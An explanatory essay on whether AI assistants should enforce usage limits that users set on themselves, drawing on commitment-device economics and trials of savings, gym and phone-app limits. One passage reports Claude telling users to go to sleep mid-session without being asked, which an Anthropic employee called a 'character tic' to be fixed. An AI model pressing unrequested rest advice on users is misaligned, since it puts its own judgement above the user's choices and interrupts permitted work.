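# Should AI Assistants Help Enforce Limits That Users Set on Their Own Usage?

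## What does it mean for an assistant to help with a limit the user has set?

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Some adults decide that they use these programs too much, or for things they would rather do themselves, and restrict their own use. Such a self-set limit might be half an hour a day, no use late at night, or no help with personal letters. A problem arises when the user wants to break the limit, because the assistant then has two conflicting instructions from the same person.

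A user might tell their assistant on Sunday, "no chatting after 11 pm", and then at 11:40 pm on Tuesday ask it about a film they have just watched. The assistant could honour Sunday's limit, remind the user of it, or enforce it.

An assistant that honours the limit treats it as a standing preference and does nothing to undermine it. It sends no notification at 11:05 pm and does not end its last reply before eleven with an offer to discuss three more films. But it yields as soon as the user changes the limit. A question typed at 11:40 pm is a fairly clear sign that the user wants an exception, so the assistant answers it. The limit applies again on Wednesday unless the user has scrapped it altogether.

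An assistant can remind the user that they have reached the limit and let them choose whether to continue. Before answering the film question, it shows a message saying that it is 11:40 and that on Sunday the user asked not to chat after eleven. The user can continue with one tap. The reminder helps someone who has lost track of the time or forgotten the rule, but it does nothing to stop someone who remembers the rule and wants to talk anyway.

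Enforcing means that the assistant, or the app around it, refuses or delays further use on the terms the user set, even if the user now asks to go on. It holds the film question until morning, or for fifteen minutes. "No chatting after 11 pm" doesn't specify what should happen if the user asks anyway, so an assistant that took it as an order to lock them out would be guessing. For the assistant to enforce the limit, the user needs to add a second instruction on Sunday, such as "and don't let me talk you out of it".

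### Whose limit it is

Several other restrictions could interrupt the same user at 11:40 pm and may look much alike on the screen, but they differ in who chose them and who can lift them.

Providers limit use for their own reasons. Anthropic gives most paying customers an allowance that starts with their first message and resets five hours later. It also sets weekly limits, and may adjust both to manage capacity and keep access fair. Someone who has spent the evening on a long task could easily run out at 11:40 pm. The chat then stops, as it would under an enforced bedtime rule, but the user didn't ask for this limit and can pay to get past it. Upgrading to a larger plan takes effect at once, and customers who have turned on usage credits can keep working and pay for the extra use.

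A parental control and a self-set limit can have the same name. In OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, "quiet hours" are times when a parent blocks a teenager's access to ChatGPT. The teenager cannot change the hours while the two accounts are linked. Either of them can unlink the accounts, but the parent is notified if the teenager does. In Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, "quiet hours" are times that users choose for themselves and can click past. Legal requirements belong with parental controls here because they also bind people who did not choose them.

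Break reminders that the user did not ask for are easier to confuse with self-set limits, because the wording can be identical. OpenAI added some to ChatGPT in August 2025. The example in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is a pop-up that asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers a button marked "Keep chatting". OpenAI decides when it appears. Claude has also given users unrequested reminders to rest, apparently without anyone planning it. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in *Fortune*, describes one conversation in which Claude did this three times in a night, and a user who said it often did so at about 8:30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called the habit a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. The reports come from Reddit posts, and the explanations that outside experts offered *Fortune*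 were conjecture. Some users found the messages thoughtful and others found them annoying. A message such as "Get some rest" at 11:40 pm is unsolicited advice unless the user asked earlier to be reminded.

### What a user can limit

The 11 pm rule limits when the user can chat, which is about the simplest thing to limit. Users can also limit how long they chat, what they chat about, and which tasks they give the assistant.

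| What the user limits | Example | What the assistant or app needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | "Half an hour a day" | Time spent so far, on every device |
| Hours of the day | "No chatting after 11 pm" | The user's local time |
| Topics | "Don't discuss my ex with me" | What the conversation is about |
| Kinds of task | "Make me try first" | Whether the user has made an attempt |

A clock and a counter can enforce the limits in the first two rows, but the other two require judgement. If a user has ruled out work questions after 11 pm but allowed everything else, and then asks for help choosing a colleague's birthday present, someone or something has to decide whether that counts as work. This limit also combines rows, as many sensible limits probably do.

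Limits on kinds of task are the least familiar from phones. Anthropic's usage dashboard sometimes asks users what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude would be faster, according to *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes a design called User Echo, which shows how "make me try first" could work. After sending a question, the user has to write a tentative answer before the model replies. The model first comments on that answer and then offers further ideas. In Elenchus, another design from the paper, the model never supplies an answer and responds only with questions that challenge the user's premises.

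Chen and Gero imposed these rules on study participants, so the limits were not self-set. The same rule would be self-set if a student switched it on for their own French homework. It would also serve a different purpose from the 11 pm rule. Chen and Gero wanted to change how people use a chatbot without discouraging them from using it. They dropped a design that put a long delay before each reply, because the delay seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. A student with a try-first rule may well spend more time with the assistant than before and still keep to the limit.

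Users can set a limit without a settings page by telling the assistant, as the user in the 11 pm case does. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a person who had turned a favourite chatbot character into "a kind of accountability partner" that made it easier to step away. The person added that the arrangement "only works because I set those limits myself". This is one person's account, but it shows that some people already use assistants to help them keep their own limits.

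### Commitment devices, soft limits and hard limits

The standard example of someone restricting their own later choices is Ulysses, or Odysseus, at the mast. In the English *Odyssey* published by the Perseus digital library, he wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his men's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to bind him tighter if he begs for release. When the song begins, he longs to hear more and signals with a frown for them to let him go, but two of the crew tie him with stronger bonds. The restraint is temporary, and the men take out the wax and unbind him once the ship is out of earshot. Unlike "no chatting after 11 pm," his order includes an instruction for what to do if he later pleads for release.

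Economists call this kind of arrangement a commitment device: a person restricts their own later choices, or makes some of them harder or more expensive. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, lists many everyday examples, such as putting the alarm clock across the room so that you have to get out of bed to turn it off, or giving a trusted friend authority over your cigarettes. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) add in *Commitment Contracts* that the motive must be to help the person carry out a plan they might otherwise abandon, not to act against somebody else. A season ticket to the opera can be a commitment device for a woman who wants to become more cultured, but not if she buys it to keep her husband away from a football game. By the same test, a user who sets an 11 pm limit only to win an argument with their partner has not made a commitment device, even though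 the setting in the app is the same either way.

Not every change of preference calls for a limit. Most people want different things at breakfast and at dinner, and they plan for both without conflict. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, uses a hotel room to show how a self-control problem differs. A traveller who knows they will want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure the room has a television, but a traveller with a self-control problem asks for a room without a television for the same reason. The second traveller is guarding against temptation, the extra pull of using something now, which they did not want to count when planning ahead.

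Commitment devices vary in how hard they are to override. The user can dismiss a soft limit at once, while a hard limit stays in place until a set time or condition, whatever the user does in the meantime. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, give an example of each. Apple's Screen Time displays a notice that time is up, with a button marked "Ignore Limit", while the desktop program Freedom can block websites with no override. In both cases, as they describe it, the present self uses a tool to hold the future self to a goal.

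An override delay falls between the two. It makes the user wait between asking to lift a limit and having it lifted. With a fifteen-minute delay, a user who asks at 11:40 pm gets the assistant back at 11:55 and can have their conversation about the film if they still want it. Other tools require effort instead of waiting. Lukoff and colleagues mention LocknType, which makes people type an arbitrary string of digits before a distracting app will open.

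The words "soft" and "hard" mean something slightly different in economics. Bryan and colleagues sort commitments by how difficult they are to break, from those that bring only a twinge of guilt to those that remove an option completely. They usually call a commitment hard when money is at stake. A promise to pay a friend $50 for every late-night chat would count as hard, even though the user could still chat.

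### Why the question is hard

When two instructions from the same user conflict, an assistant usually follows the later one. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the rules that OpenAI has written for its models, summarises the order of precedence for instructions of equal authority as explicit over implicit, then later over earlier. This is what people want when they ask for a short email and then decide on a longer one. But a rule that always favours the later request would defeat the 11 pm rule and every other self-set limit, because a limit has an effect only when a later request goes against it.

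Human helpers face the same difficulty. If somebody asks us to constrain them later, against their wishes at that time, Schelling asks, "how do we decide which side we are on?" He also asks whether we may keep a promise to frustrate them after they have released us from it. He thought most familiar cases were easy. Few of us hesitate to be firm with a person who will be late for work if they don't get out of bed. He found other cases much less clear, including one of his own. As a boy he admired the polar explorer Richard Byrd and went to bed with one blanket too few, to toughen himself. Every night he woke up cold and cursed his decision, and every evening, when he was warm, he made it again. Decades later, he still did not know whether the plan would have done him any good.

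Bryan and colleagues put the problem more formally with a runner, Rachel. Before a ten-mile training session, she signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Let B be the true benefit of running and C the true cost. At home, Rachel believes that the benefit exceeds the cost (B₀ > C₀). She signs because she expects to believe the reverse on the road (B₁ < C₁). The contract makes her better off only if the penalty is large enough to change her choice on the road (B₁ + 1,000 > C₁) and she was right at home that the benefit exceeds the cost (B > C). If the penalty is too small, she walks and loses the money. If it is large enough but she was wrong at home, she keeps running when she would have done better to walk.

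We can't tell from Rachel's two choices alone which one rests on better information. She can feel her knee on the road, while at home she may have forgotten how much the last run hurt, or she may be thinking more clearly. The same is true of the user at 11:40 pm. An airline may have just cancelled their morning flight, which they could not have known on Sunday, or they may only want to keep talking about the film. An assistant can sometimes tell which from the request, but often it cannot, so it has no simple way to decide when Sunday's choice should prevail.

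Developers' general principles give reasons both for and against enforcing the limit. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to attend to what users want from the present interaction and also to their long-term flourishing. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection", and the user seems to have reflected before giving Sunday's instruction. But it also asks Claude to avoid paternalism and respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, which covers the user's decision on Tuesday as well as the one on Sunday.

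Ulysses gave his orders to a crew with nothing to gain from untying him, but the user gives both instructions to a company's product, and the company may profit from the second. Companies track engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. It also says that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that they will subscribe for the long term. A user who comes back at 11:40 pm on Tuesday counts as returning, while one who finds the app locked may be grateful the next morning or may cancel. The company also has a reason to want less use, since every message from a subscriber on a flat fee adds to its computing costs. But the company that collects the fee also designs the screen that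 the user sees at 11:40 pm, including the size of the button for carrying on.

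## Why do people bind themselves, and does it work for savings, smoking and exercise?

A self-set limit can only help someone who would otherwise depart from their own plan. Economists describe such a person with a simple model. Let x be the number of minutes the person chats with an assistant in a day, and let u(x) be the value the person places on those minutes when planning ahead. When the time comes, the person chooses as if the minutes were worth u(x) + γx, where γ (gamma) is the strength of the temptation.

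Suppose u(x) = 6x − 0.05x². An additional minute is then worth 6 − 0.1x units. This falls to zero at 60 minutes, so the person plans to chat for an hour. If γ is 2, an additional minute seems to be worth 8 − 0.1x units once they are chatting, so they chat for 80 minutes in total. By the planner's measure, 60 minutes are worth 180 units and 80 minutes only 160, so temptation leaves this person 20 units a day worse off.

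If the temptation is weaker, with γ at 1, the person overshoots by ten minutes instead of twenty but loses only 5 units instead of 20, because the first few minutes past the hour do almost no harm. Someone who runs over by a little may have no reason to set a limit.

Calling the 20 units a loss assumes that the planner's preferences are the right ones to judge by. Economists usually make this assumption, and Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, gives as a reason that the person shares the planner's preferences whenever the choice concerns only future days. The assumption could still be wrong in some cases, such as that of Rachel the runner.

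Economists have since estimated temptation of this kind in social media use. Most research on savings, smoking and exercise uses a closely related idea called present bias, in which people multiply the value of everything that comes later by a weight β (beta) below 1. This idea suits activities with an immediate cost and a delayed benefit. Suppose a gym visit takes $8 worth of effort and brings $10 worth of later health. A week ahead, β reduces both amounts equally, so the person plans to go. On the day, with β at 0.7, the benefit counts for only $7 against $8 of effort, so they stay at home.

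### Who wants a limit

A sophisticated person foresees their own lapses of self-control, and a naive person does not. In the chat example, the sophisticated person knows on Sunday that they will chat for 80 minutes on Tuesday, so they would value a limit that reliably stopped them at 60 at 20 units a day. The naive person loses the same 20 units but expects to stop at 60 without help, so they see no point in a limit. A partially naive person who expects γ to be 1 predicts 70 minutes and thinks a limit would save them 5 units. If the nuisance of living with a limit takes away 8 units a day, only the sophisticated person sets one, although all three would gain from it.

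Most of the field evidence that Laibson reviews suggests that people are quite naive about their own present bias. He describes an experiment by Fedyk (2017) in which participants apparently recognised this bias quite well in others but not in themselves. Their average β was 0.82, where 1 means no present bias. Their predictions implied a β of 0.87 for one another and 1.03 for themselves.

People bind themselves for reasons besides fear of a lapse. In the laboratory experiments of *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit in advance to a more rewarding option that required effort or waiting. They often did, and committing helped them. Their choices fitted the idea that they were trying to maximise their own motivation better than the idea that they were guarding against failing willpower.

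### What happened when researchers offered commitments

The best-known savings experiment took place at a bank in the Philippines. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and a month later offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a locked account. Clients who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The lock had no other benefit, so it should have appealed only to people who wanted to restrain themselves. Of the 710 clients, 202 accepted. The account raised savings by 81% on average, and *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* concludes that the change was lasting, not just a response to a new product.

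Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account with a harsher condition. Smokers who accepted deposited money for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed and forfeited it to charity if they failed. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer had no effect on those who refused it, it must have raised the chance of passing by about 27 points among those who accepted. The paper discloses that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

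Researchers often test commitments in gyms because gyms record every visit. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. A person without a self-control problem has nothing to gain from the condition, but about half of the members chose it. The researchers then imposed the condition on randomly selected members, regardless of which option they had chosen. It increased attendance, but no more among members who had chosen it (3.5 extra visits) than among those who had not (4.0).

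Other trials suggest that having money at stake matters, but their results differ on how long the effect lasts. *Put a Bet on It* (Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of contract among 1,629 members of a Stockholm gym. Contracts with a financial penalty raised visits by 21%, and those without one by 8%. *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2012) tested paying workers at a large American company to use the company gym. Most of the effect faded after the payments stopped, but when workers could also stake money on continuing, a change was still detectable a year later. In *Commitment Lotteries Promote Physical Activity Among Overweight Adults*, by contrast, attendance fell after thirteen weekly lottery deadlines, though a further deadline at 26 weeks partly prevented the decline.

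Deadlines are probably the closest of these devices to an evening limit on an assistant, because they restrict when something happens. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) let students choose binding deadlines for their essays, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. Setting no early deadlines would have kept all their options open, yet about seven in ten students committed to earlier dates, and they met every one. Bisin and Hyndman tested self-set deadlines without allowing late work, and got mixed results. With a single task, 57% of the people who could set a deadline finished on time, against 46% of a control group. With three tasks, those who could set deadlines did worse than the control group, at 37% against 47%.

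### How often people kept their commitments

Average effects hide a lot of failure. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) compiles take-up (the share of people offered a device who use it) and follow-through for many such experiments. The table gives those figures for several of them, along with Carrera and colleagues' own result for the 12-visit contract.

| Commitment | Take-up | Follow-through among those who took it up |
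|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | 28% | 10% of those with a target amount reached it within a year |
| Savings forfeited for smoking | 11% | 34% passed the test at six months |
| Stake on never going 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% succeeded |
| $80 only for 12 gym visits in four weeks | 49% | 65% succeeded |
| Self-set essay deadlines | 68% | 100% handed in on time |
| Halved pay for missing a self-set data-entry target | 36% | 97% met the target |

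A failed commitment can still do some good. A smoker who fails the test may have cut down, and a saver who misses a target may have more money than before. But half of the clients who opened Ashraf and colleagues' locked account never made another deposit.

The data-entry workers in Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) had the best record apart from the students. They chose cautious targets, and their employer set a penalty large enough to hurt. In John's experiment, people chose the penalty as well as the target, and the results were much worse.

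John worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and 913 people on low incomes who had a large expense coming, such as school fees or house repairs. Everyone drew up a savings plan with a bank representative and could open a free ordinary account. John then offered a randomly chosen half of them an account that made the plan binding. They would have to pay in a fixed amount every week or two, and if they defaulted, a penalty they had chosen themselves would go to charity. Of those offered this account, 27% accepted.

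By their goal dates, people offered the instalment account had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more at the bank than the control group, whose members had saved 27 pesos. John offered another quarter of the sample a locked account like Ashraf and colleagues', which added only 148 pesos. But 55% of the people who opened the instalment account defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the account opened, before the savers had built up much.

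John's preferred explanation for the defaults is that many savers chose penalties too small to hold them to their plans. People who were more aware of their present bias were less likely to open the account, and when they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Bad luck, such as job loss or illness, could explain some defaults, but random setbacks would have interrupted savers at all stages of their plans, whereas most people either stopped at once or finished.

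Rachel would lose her money if her penalty were too small, and the chat example shows why someone might choose such a penalty. Suppose the person agrees to pay a penalty if they chat for more than an hour. In the moment, chatting for 80 minutes looks 20 units better than stopping at 60, so a penalty below 20 will not stop them. The partially naive person, who expects γ to be 1, thinks continuing will look only 5 units better, so they choose a penalty of 6. On Tuesday they chat for 80 minutes anyway and pay the penalty. By their own measure, they end up with 154 units, compared with 160 if they had never made the agreement.

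People can therefore want commitment without being fully sophisticated about their self-control. A completely naive person sees no need for it, but someone slightly too optimistic may want it more than someone with an accurate view of themselves, because the optimist underestimates how strong the commitment has to be and so what it will cost. The harm in John's experiment also depended on the penalty. A weak limit with no penalty might be useless without making anybody poorer.

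### When people accept a limit by mistake

Carrera and colleagues found another reason not to assume that a choice reflects a considered wish. Besides the contracts for going to the gym more, they offered contracts for going less, in which members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they stayed below a certain number of visits. Hardly anyone joins a gym wanting help to go less, yet between 27% and 34% of members chose the conditional payment, depending on the threshold. Of those who chose to commit to at least 12 visits, 43% also chose to commit to 11 or fewer.

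Nobody trying to control their future behaviour would want both a contract to visit the gym more and a contract to visit it less. Carrera and colleagues checked whether members had misread the questions and found evidence against it. Members who expected to come often thought they would probably fulfil the contract for more visits and probably not the one for fewer. Almost all of them also passed the attention tests. The researchers conclude that people judge unfamiliar contracts with a lot of random error. Some people may also like to say yes, or assume that whoever offers a contract has a good reason for it.

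Random mistakes inflate take-up even when people are equally likely to err in either direction. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will choose it, and most of them will not have wanted it. An app that asked every new user to pick a daily limit could easily collect many limits set by mistake, although no gym experiment can show how many.

Wrong beliefs also played a part. On average, members predicted that they would visit 11.5 times in four weeks without payment, but they went 7.2 times. The researchers showed some members their own attendance record and told them that earlier participants had overestimated. Among these members, take-up of the contracts for more visits fell by about 8 percentage points, apparently because they became less confident that they would earn the money. In simple theory, people who learn of their weakness should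 want more help with it.

Carrera and colleagues estimate that members who took the 12-visit contract lost $18.69 each on average, judged by their long-run interests. The loss came from members who gave up an $80 payment and then failed to earn it back. Leaving the money out, the health benefits of the extra visits were somewhat greater than the effort they took. The dollar figure depends on a model of present bias and on judging members' welfare by their long-run interests, which the researchers acknowledge is open to dispute, but the pattern of choices depends on neither. Brodeur (2024) reproduced the analysis and confirmed its main results.

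I would not extend the welfare estimate to every commitment device, because the participants belonged to a single gym, the stakes were modest, and they had only one round of choices in which to learn. Experience seems to help. Among Kaur and colleagues' data-entry workers, those who showed signs of a self-control problem were the ones who chose binding targets, but this pattern appeared only after they had worked under such contracts repeatedly.

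### Why commitment is so rare outside experiments

Shops and app stores sell few products that restrain their customers, which is surprising if many people are at least partly aware of their lapses. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, notes that usually only a minority of participants in experiments choose to restrict their own choices, that they rarely agree to pay much for it, and that very little commitment has appeared in the market without the involvement of behavioural economists or their students. His 2018 list of pure commitment products on sale was still short, and included web-blocking software such as Freedom and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. He added that many people delete apps to stop themselves using them, as he had done with a chess game.

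Some people do give up money to bind themselves, as about a third of drinkers in India did when Schilbach offered them payments that depended on passing an alcohol test. But whose money is at risk seems to matter a great deal. Across the experiments with penalties that Carrera and colleagues list, take-up averaged 47% when participants risked money the researchers had given them and 22% when they risked their own.

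Laibson's explanation is that commitment often isn't worthwhile, even for a sophisticated person. He imagines someone with a β of 0.7 who has to do a one-hour task. The hour costs them $20 on average, but anywhere from nothing to $40 on a given day, and each day of delay costs $5. A binding deadline would prevent procrastination, but it might also force them to do the task on a day when they badly need the hour for something else. In this case they prefer to stay flexible. If arranging the commitment costs another $5 in money and trouble, it also stops being worthwhile in most of the other cases he considers. Partial naivety reduces demand further, because people who underestimate their procrastination also underestimate what a deadline would save them. Laibson calls commitment a "hothouse flower", but he expects that free or nearly free versions could attract people. A limit that a user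 can set by typing one sentence to an assistant would be nearly free.

Some people may not need commitment because temptation is not what upsets their plans. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) asked participants to divide a set of tasks between that evening and a day later in the week, and let them change their minds when the evening came. A week later, some participants saw a record of how much work they had put off and how badly they had predicted their own bedtimes. Those who had procrastinated in the first week put off less after seeing the record, which should not have happened if present bias alone had caused their delays. Breig and colleagues classify 39% of the procrastinators who saw the record as too optimistic about the demands on their time, 25% as present-biased and 21% as both. An accurate record may help people who underestimate those demands more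 than a binding limit would.

The record also made procrastinators in this experiment more willing to commit, whereas information made the gym members less willing. This may be because Breig and colleagues' participants could commit to the division of work they had chosen that morning, while the gym members had to reach a target they now doubted they would reach.

Laibson's 2018 lecture adds that people accept many commitments without seeking them out. Employers set deadlines and ask for progress reports, universities assign graded problem sets, and mortgages make borrowers save by repaying the loan. These institutions seldom advertise their restrictions. In his account, people choose an employer or university by its reputation and how others have fared there, without working out how each rule will affect them. They may therefore end up with useful restraints they would never have asked for,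 so weak demand for a commitment device does not show that people would gain nothing from one.

Choosing a limit also does not show that it will do the person any good. A user who asks an assistant not to chat after 11 pm gives better evidence of what they want than a stranger's guess about their interests. But they may have misjudged how strong the temptation will be, picked the wrong hour, or accepted a suggestion without much thought. The request is more convincing if the user renews it after living with the limit for a month.

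## Do screen-time and app limits reduce use and make people better off?

Studies of phone app limits show what happens when people live with a restriction for weeks and can change it. The most informative experiment is reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021), by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads. The ads did not mention phones or social media, so they should not have drawn mainly people worried about their own use.

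Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app made for the experiment that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The economists focused on six apps or kinds of app that people find especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these six, out of 333 minutes on the phone.

The experiment randomly gave 60% of participants a feature for setting limits and, in a separate random draw, offered a quarter of all participants a bonus for using the six apps less during three particular weeks. Some people got both, and some got neither. This factorial design let the economists estimate the effects of the feature and the bonus separately from the same 1,933 people.

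Participants with the limit feature could set a daily number of minutes for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit for the same day. Phone Dashboard sent warnings when five minutes and one minute remained, then shut the app. Participants who wanted to continue could ask for more time, but the researchers randomly varied the rule for granting it, and most participants had to wait or could not get more time at all. Participants could also permanently opt out of the limits, and about 4% did.

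### How much less people used the apps

The researchers did not pay anyone to set a limit. Even so, over 12 weeks, people with the feature spent an average of 22 minutes a day (16%) less on the six apps than people without it. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the last week, six weeks after the final survey, so it is unlikely that the limits worked only because they were new.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), that 89% of people with the feature used it, meaning that they set a binding limit at some point. In the original paper, they add that 78% still had one in the final three weeks. A limit counted as binding if it would have cut into the person's use on at least one day of the three weeks before the feature arrived, which is a fairly easy test to pass. The 78% is more informative, because someone might set a limit on the first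 day to please the researchers but would have less reason to keep it for three months. Both figures are far above the 28% who accepted a locked savings account in the Philippines.

Many of Carrera and colleagues' gym members accepted contracts they cannot have wanted, so high take-up alone is weak evidence that people want limits. Allcott and colleagues argue that mistakes matter less in their experiment because participants could revise their limits every day for 12 weeks, while the gym members chose once from an unfamiliar list. People who set tighter limits also valued the feature more and reported more signs of addiction, as one would expect if they were setting limits deliberately.

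After participants had had the feature for three weeks, the researchers measured how much they valued it. Participants made a series of choices between keeping the feature for three more weeks and giving it up for a payment, which started at $20 and fell with each choice. A few randomly selected participants got what they had chosen in one of the rounds, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. On average, people were willing to forgo $4.20 to keep the feature. About 58% would give up some money for it, and 20% would give up more than $10.

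The limits reduced total screen time less than they reduced use of the six apps. People cut their use of those apps by 22 minutes a day but spent about 12 minutes more on other apps, where they had set fewer limits. They also reported using the six apps about 4 minutes a day more on other devices, such as tablets, although that estimate is only marginally significant. On these figures, total phone use fell by about 10 minutes a day and total screen time by perhaps 6.

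Some of this switching may have been what people wanted. The average participant wanted to use Facebook 22% less and to spend slightly more time on music and podcasts. But someone who limits one app because they want to use their phone less should expect about half of the saved time to go to another app.

People also set stricter limits than they kept. Their limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people asked for more time when they reached a limit.

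The bonus had a larger effect. Participants earned $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average over the three weeks, or $2.50 for each hour they stayed off the apps. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day (39%), with no detectable switch to other apps. The economists do not know why people with limits switched apps so much more than people with a bonus.

### How 22 minutes becomes 48

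In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received the bonus still used the six apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group. In the three weeks after that, they used them 12 minutes a day less. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, meaning that using them now makes people want to use them more later.

Allcott and colleagues use this result to estimate how much temptation increases use in the long run. Their model combines the temptation term γ from the chat example with a stock of past use, which makes further use more attractive. The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day in one three-week period and 19 minutes in the next, so each minute cut in the first period led to a cut of about 0.34 of a minute in the second (19/56). In the model, the effect falls to 0.10 of a minute in the third period and continues to shrink. The cuts in all periods after the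 first add up to 0.49 of a minute.

Suppose that someone permanently cuts their use by one minute a day. Their weaker habit then removes about another half-minute. Losing that half-minute weakens the habit again, which removes 0.49 × 0.49 of a minute, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … = 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 minutes,

so habit nearly doubles the direct effect. For the direct effect of temptation, the economists take the reduction in the first three weeks with limits, which was 24.3 minutes a day. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes, or 31% of the 153 minutes that people spent on the six apps at the start.

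The 48 minutes are an estimate of how much less people would use the apps if temptation disappeared for good, not of how much a limit reduces use. If habits weaken in the way the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

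The estimate could also be too low. The economists assume that the limits removed all the temptation, which is doubtful because people often asked for more time. Most of the other assumptions they tried gave a larger estimate. The 22-minute figure doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it comes from directly comparing two randomly assigned groups.

Temptation also affects some people much more than others. According to the model, it adds more than 100 minutes of use a day for 13% of participants, but less than 10 minutes for about a quarter (26% in the paper, 22% in the brief).

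### Other trials of limits and blockers

Researchers have tested many other self-control tools, usually on small groups of students. *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools* (Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2023) reviewed 62 papers and pooled the studies that measured how long people used a device, website or app before and after they got a tool. The pooled reduction was Hedges' g = 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.68). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

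This estimate comes from only seven studies, which had 15 to 61 participants each and lasted about 23 days on average. Their results looked consistent, with an I² (the percentage of variation between studies that chance does not explain) of 0%. But the reviewers had already removed two studies with extreme results, and because so few remained, the confidence interval for I² extended up to 62%.

Some of the reviewers' choices probably made the tools look more effective than they are. When a paper tested several versions of a tool, the reviewers used the results of the most effective one. They also used before-and-after comparisons, even for studies that had a control group. People may join a study when their use is unusually high, and would then cut down somewhat without any tool. This bias may be small, because use in Allcott and colleagues' control group was fairly steady, but the pooled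 figure is still best treated as an upper estimate.

The reviewers found little evidence about lasting change. Only four of the 43 evaluations they examined kept tracking people after taking the tool away. In two that measured time spent, people returned almost to their old level of use. A limit may therefore need to stay in place to keep working, even after someone has followed it for several weeks.

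Few trials have tested the limits built into phones. *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (Zimmermann and Sobolev, 2022) compared 112 people who either committed to time limits, turned their screens grey, or only monitored their use. According to *Active nudging towards digital well-being* (Vu and Tagliabue, 2025), the time limits combined two iPhone settings: App Limits, which restricts particular apps, and Downtime, which blocks apps on a schedule. The grey screen reduced use immediately and substantially. The limits reduced it more gradually and by less, although participants had expected conscious self-regulation to work best. Monitoring alone had no effect.

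Vu and Tagliabue then ran a week-long trial of the same two iPhone settings and found no significant reduction in screen time. Only 17 people completed the trial, so it could easily have missed an effect of the usual size. Hoong had earlier encouraged people to adopt such tools in a small experiment that Allcott and colleagues describe as an important forerunner of theirs. According to *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026), Hoong found that iPhone limits can reduce time in the apps they cover. The trials suggest that built-in limits have some effect, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

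### Do people feel better?

People might use their phones less without being any happier, so Allcott and colleagues asked participants 16 questions about signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of the phone or using it longer than intended. They also sent some of the questions by text message. The limits and the bonus both improved people's scores by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. The limits also narrowed the gap between people's actual and ideal phone use by about 5 percentage points.

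General well-being changed less. A single score combined seven answers about happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression, concentration, distraction and sleep. The limits raised this score by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18). The bonus raised it by 0.09, which was significant on its own (p ≈ 0.026) but less convincing after correcting for testing several outcomes. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

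These two estimates are roughly proportional to the time people saved, which was 22 minutes with the limits and 56 with the bonus. The limits may have improved well-being by too little for an experiment of this size to detect, or they may have had no effect.

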